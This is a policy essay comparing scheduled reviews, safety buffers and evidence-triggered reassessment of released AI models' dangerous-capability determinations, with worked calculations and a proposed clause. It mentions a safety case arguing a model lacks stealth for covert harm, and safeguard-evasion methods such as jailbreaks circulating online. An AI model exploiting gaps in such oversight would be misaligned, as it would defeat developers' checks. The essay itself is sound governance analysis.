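A duty to reopen works better than scheduled reviews once a developer has evidence that a released model is more capable than previously thought, because under scheduled reviews the developer could leave that evidence until the next review. But if nobody has tried new methods on an old model, there is no new evidence to trigger the duty, so scheduled reviews work better. A safety buffer gives developers more time in both cases, but they cannot yet measure how much.

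A safety buffer is meant to make reopening unnecessary by leaving enough room below the threshold to cover any improvement in elicitation before the next review. A developer that also commits to reopening an assessment when new evidence appears expects its buffer to fail sometimes. Anthropic made both commitments in 2023. It set a sixfold buffer and promised to stop selling a model to new customers if the model turned out to be under-elicited.

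### How long does a buffer last?

Let B be the buffer, meaning the factor by which a model's effective compute would have to grow before the model reached the threshold. Let G(t) be the gain from elicitation methods that appear in the t months after the assessment, converted into the same unit. A determination of "below" stays correct as long as:

G(t) < B

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the buffer B was about 6 for a model that had only just reached the warning mark. If a new prompting technique improves such a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, the determination holds. If new tools improve it as much as a 20-fold increase would, which is roughly what Davidson and colleagues estimated for one small model, it ends up past the threshold by a factor of 20 / 6, or about 3.3.

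Part of the buffer could already be gone at release. Suppose a model in training scored just below the warning mark, and Anthropic then increased its effective compute 3.9-fold, just short of the fourfold increase that required another test. Unless the three-month rule led to a test first, the remaining buffer would be 6 / 3.9, or about 1.5, which is too small to cover a fivefold gain. Anthropic acknowledged that more dangerous models might need a test after every doubling, or a larger buffer to allow for progress in elicitation.

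How often a developer needs to review a model depends on how fast the gains arrive, which nobody has measured for an unchanged model. The table shows how much buffer steady growth would use up at each of three invented rates.

| Time for elicitation gains to double | Over 1 month | Over 6 months | Over 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 2 | 2.2 |

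A sixfold buffer would survive six months at the two slower rates but not at the fastest. (Seven months is about the longest that a finding can wait under Anthropic's current policy.)

A review does not restore the buffer for an unchanged model. If gains double every three months, the first six months reduce a sixfold buffer to a factor of 1.5, and the model crosses the threshold less than two months after the six-month review. A reviewer who asked only whether the model was still below the threshold would correctly answer yes but miss that it would soon cross. The reviewer also has to ask whether the remaining buffer will last until the next review, and the developer has to strengthen its safeguards early if it won't.

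These calculations assume that gains on ordinary benchmarks carry over to dangerous abilities, that the original testers had not already used the new techniques, and that successive gains multiply. The last two assumptions probably make the calculations too pessimistic. But some scaffolds give a model abilities that no amount of extra training would, and a buffer in effective compute can't cover those abilities.

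In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure for its safety buffer, though it described a precise buffer as an aspirational goal. This was more honest than keeping a number that the science of evaluations could not support, but it left outsiders unable to check whether a given capability gain would fit within the buffer.

### Arguments for scheduled reviews

Cost is the most obvious argument, but it varies by test. At about $3,550 per model, running AISI's hacking tasks on 12 released models twice a year would cost about $85,000. Biology is much harder to test, as Anthropic's inconclusive laboratory trial showed. Outside review also takes time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of a single published safety case that took about four person-months.

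A developer that did this much work for every alarming report would soon run out of staff, because most reports will be wrong. Suppose it receives 200 reports a year, of which four are right. At four person-months each, investigating all of them fully would take 800 person-months. Now suppose it runs a quick screening test first, which catches 90% of the correct reports and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

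correct reports flagged: 0.90 × 4 = 3.6
wrong reports flagged: 0.05 × 196 = 9.8

The developer would then need about 13 full investigations, taking about 54 person-months. These figures are invented, but they suggest that noise is a better reason to screen reports before acting on them than to leave them all until the next review.

Anthropic's three-month schedule pushed its teams towards frequent tests at the expense of better ones, which supports longer intervals between scheduled tests. It is a weaker argument against requiring tests in response to new evidence. An evidence trigger calls for a test only when something has changed, so it could easily lead to less testing than a quarterly schedule. It would crowd out better work in the same way only if plausible reports arrived every week.

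Some evidence also suggests that regular reports change how a company behaves. Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that colleagues have since objected to proposed changes because they would have to explain the changes in the next update. An occasional duty to reopen a determination might not create this habit.

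Developers can also argue that a stronger successor soon makes an old model irrelevant. This holds if the successor is just as easy to misuse, because an attacker then has little reason to use the old model. But a new model that crosses a threshold normally comes with stronger safeguards, which may make the old model easier to misuse than the new one. Developers may also stop releasing successors. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. During the pause, outsiders will keep finding better ways to use the models already on sale.

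Karnofsky mainly objects to rigid commitments in general. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause development. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He argues that Anthropic can be more honest in a Risk Report because no drastic consequence follows from the report's conclusions. He also warns that when staff think a rule is unreasonable, they may follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

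This is a good argument against severe automatic consequences, such as a halt to all development, but a weaker one against a duty to look again. Karnofsky wants commitments that reduce risk a lot with little commercial harm, and thinks the best targets are ambitious but achievable. Retesting an old model within a few weeks is achievable, unlike protecting its weights from the best-resourced states. Some of the pressure would remain, though, because a developer would still hope for a favourable result if an unfavourable one meant restricting a popular product.

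### Arguments for acting on evidence

Scheduled reviews suit gains that arrive gradually. In its October 2024 self-review, Anthropic thought it was fairly safe to go without a precise buffer because capabilities were improving smoothly as models grew. But elicitation can improve suddenly. A single new scaffold can bring a 20-fold gain, and if it appears the day after a six-monthly review, the determination will be wrong until the next one. Findings that arrive at random times between six-monthly reviews wait three months on average.

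A scheduled review can also cover old models only briefly. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misalignment begins on page 17. The section on models other than Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 begins on page 75, and the next section on page 76. That may be enough for misalignment, where an argument about the most capable models often covers weaker ones. But such brief coverage would be a poor way to find out whether a new scaffold had made a two-year-old model useful to a hacker.

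Barrett and colleagues found a similar weakness in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is based on the claim that the model lacks the stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm covertly. Google DeepMind extended the argument to the model's immediate successors for four months, but did not link that period to anything measurable. The reviewers warn that even a good safety case "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings change, unless there is a way to maintain it. They also point out that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities the model is said to lack, because those abilities make better products.

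Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI agree with Karnofsky that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. They came to see Risk Reports as a real improvement in transparency. But they worry that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances. They think it could have made more unilateral commitments that impose little burden, such as requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. A promise to retest released models would be another such commitment, though they don't propose it.

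The weakness of an evidence trigger is that it rewards a developer for not looking. The two designs therefore fail in different situations:

| What happens after the assessment | Buffer and scheduled review | Evidence trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A small gain that fits within the buffer | Correctly does nothing | May cause an unnecessary reassessment |
| A large gain that the developer learns about | Leaves the determination wrong until the next review | Leads to a reassessment within weeks |
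| A large gain that nobody has tested on the old model | Finds it at the next review, if the review includes new tests | Does nothing |

### Proposals that combine the two

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes one combination. The developer writes a safety case at release and attaches measurable indicators to its claims, an idea taken from a safety standard for self-driving cars. The developer also sets a limit for each indicator in advance. If a measurement passes its limit, the developer knows which claim has lost its support and which parts of the argument to revise. For a model below the cyber threshold, one indicator might be the best score anyone has achieved with it on a set of hacking tasks.

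*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) addresses the same problem in aviation by linking measurements of a system's safety in operation to the risk model behind its safety case. AI developers have a harder task because a model can gain new abilities when a third party publishes software, which doesn't usually happen to aircraft.

Fixing indicators in advance makes it harder for a developer to explain away bad news, but the indicators can go out of date. Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance in 2024, partly because predefined tests could miss new risks and its most accurate tests changed often. A developer could allow itself to replace an outdated indicator, provided that it also applied the new one to its released models.

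Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how continuous testing can shrink the buffer that a developer needs. Their hypothetical developer keeps a team looking for ways around its safeguards after release, including methods that circulate on social media and black markets. It keeps its deployment within two limits:

- Its conservative forecast of the risk one month ahead must stay below the acceptable level.
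- It must be able to correct a rising risk within one month, by repairing safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

If both hold, the risk should never exceed the acceptable level. The month is a placeholder for however long the developer needs to notice a problem and respond. The buffer then has to cover only that time. If elicitation gains doubled every three months, a buffer factor of 1.3 would be enough for one month, whereas six-monthly reviews would need a factor of 4.

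The method would work less well for capabilities. Clymer and colleagues start with a model that the developer already considers dangerous and assess how well its safeguards hold. If every safeguard fails, the risk rises only to that of the unprotected model, which the developer can estimate beforehand. Nobody can set a similar upper limit on what the next scaffold will let a model do, so a sudden gain could use up the whole buffer in a day.

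Other recent work treats a safety case as something to maintain after release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases that concentrate on the decision to deploy, and contrasts them with aerospace, where safety depends on engineering decisions throughout development. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that safety policies and safety cases inform each other. In AISI's example, if a jailbreak appears on social media, an incident team could consult the safety case from the model's release to decide whether its safeguards are still good enough.

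Barrett and colleagues are the most specific about what a developer should write down. They ask for the conditions that require a reassessment, a process for using what the developer learns in operation, and explicit limits on when the safety case applies. One of their conditions is that continuous evaluation detects a jump in capability, which could happen even if the model hasn't changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's policy lacked this kind of detail. At the time, the policy allowed updates to a safety case "if deemed necessary" without explaining what would make an update necessary.

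### What would a firm clause say?

A clause that answered all seven questions about a trigger could combine an evidence trigger with scheduled tests, for example:

1. The developer will screen a released model if a new method raises the score of that model or a comparable one by at least ten points on a test for a capability threshold. It will also do so if anyone sends it results or logs suggesting that the model can do something its assessment ruled out.
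2. The developer will act when it has reason to believe such evidence, without waiting to confirm it.
3. Every six months, the developer will test its released models with the best methods it uses on its newest model. It may test one model on behalf of a group only if that model is the closest in the group to the threshold.
4. If a model reaches the warning mark, or the screening leaves serious doubt, the developer will make the capability determination again. It will also review any other determination that relied on the old one.
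5. The developer will finish screening within 10 working days and the new determination within another 20. If it needs a longer trial, it will keep the limits in point 6 in place until the trial ends.
6. While it makes the new determination, the developer will restrict the ability in question, for instance by blocking some requests or serving only vetted customers. If the model proves to be above the threshold, the restrictions will stay until full safeguards are ready. If the developer cannot restrict the ability, it will withdraw the model.
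7. The developer will send the results to an outside evaluator and publish the new determination beside the old one, without details that would help an attacker.

The normal maximum is 30 working days, or six weeks. The ten days for screening match what US product-safety rules normally allow for an investigation, and 20 days is appropriate for most model evaluations under the EU's code of practice. The ten-point rule suits a test with about 100 tasks, where luck alone would rarely produce a larger change. Tests with fewer tasks would need a higher threshold.

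Point 4 matters most for evidence that is hard to reproduce. In the hypothetical case of the security firm's logs, serious doubt would remain after ten failed attempts to repeat the attack, so the developer would still have to make a new determination.

Karnofsky's objection applies to point 6, because even temporary restrictions give staff a reason to hope that a model stays below the warning mark. But restricting one ability should create much less pressure than pausing development, and the outside evaluator in point 7 would make it harder to defend a conclusion that merely suits the developer. The six-monthly tests in point 3 would be cheap to run for hacking. For biology, they could not include a new laboratory trial for every old model, so the developer would have to use quicker and less conclusive tests.

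A developer could also rewrite the clause, though this can take time even when insiders push for it. Karnofsky began pushing for the new version of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, and it took effect a year later. A commenter on his post objected that Anthropic employees had described the old policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to a mast. If a developer wanted outsiders to rely on a duty to reopen, it could promise that any amendment would apply only to models released afterwards.
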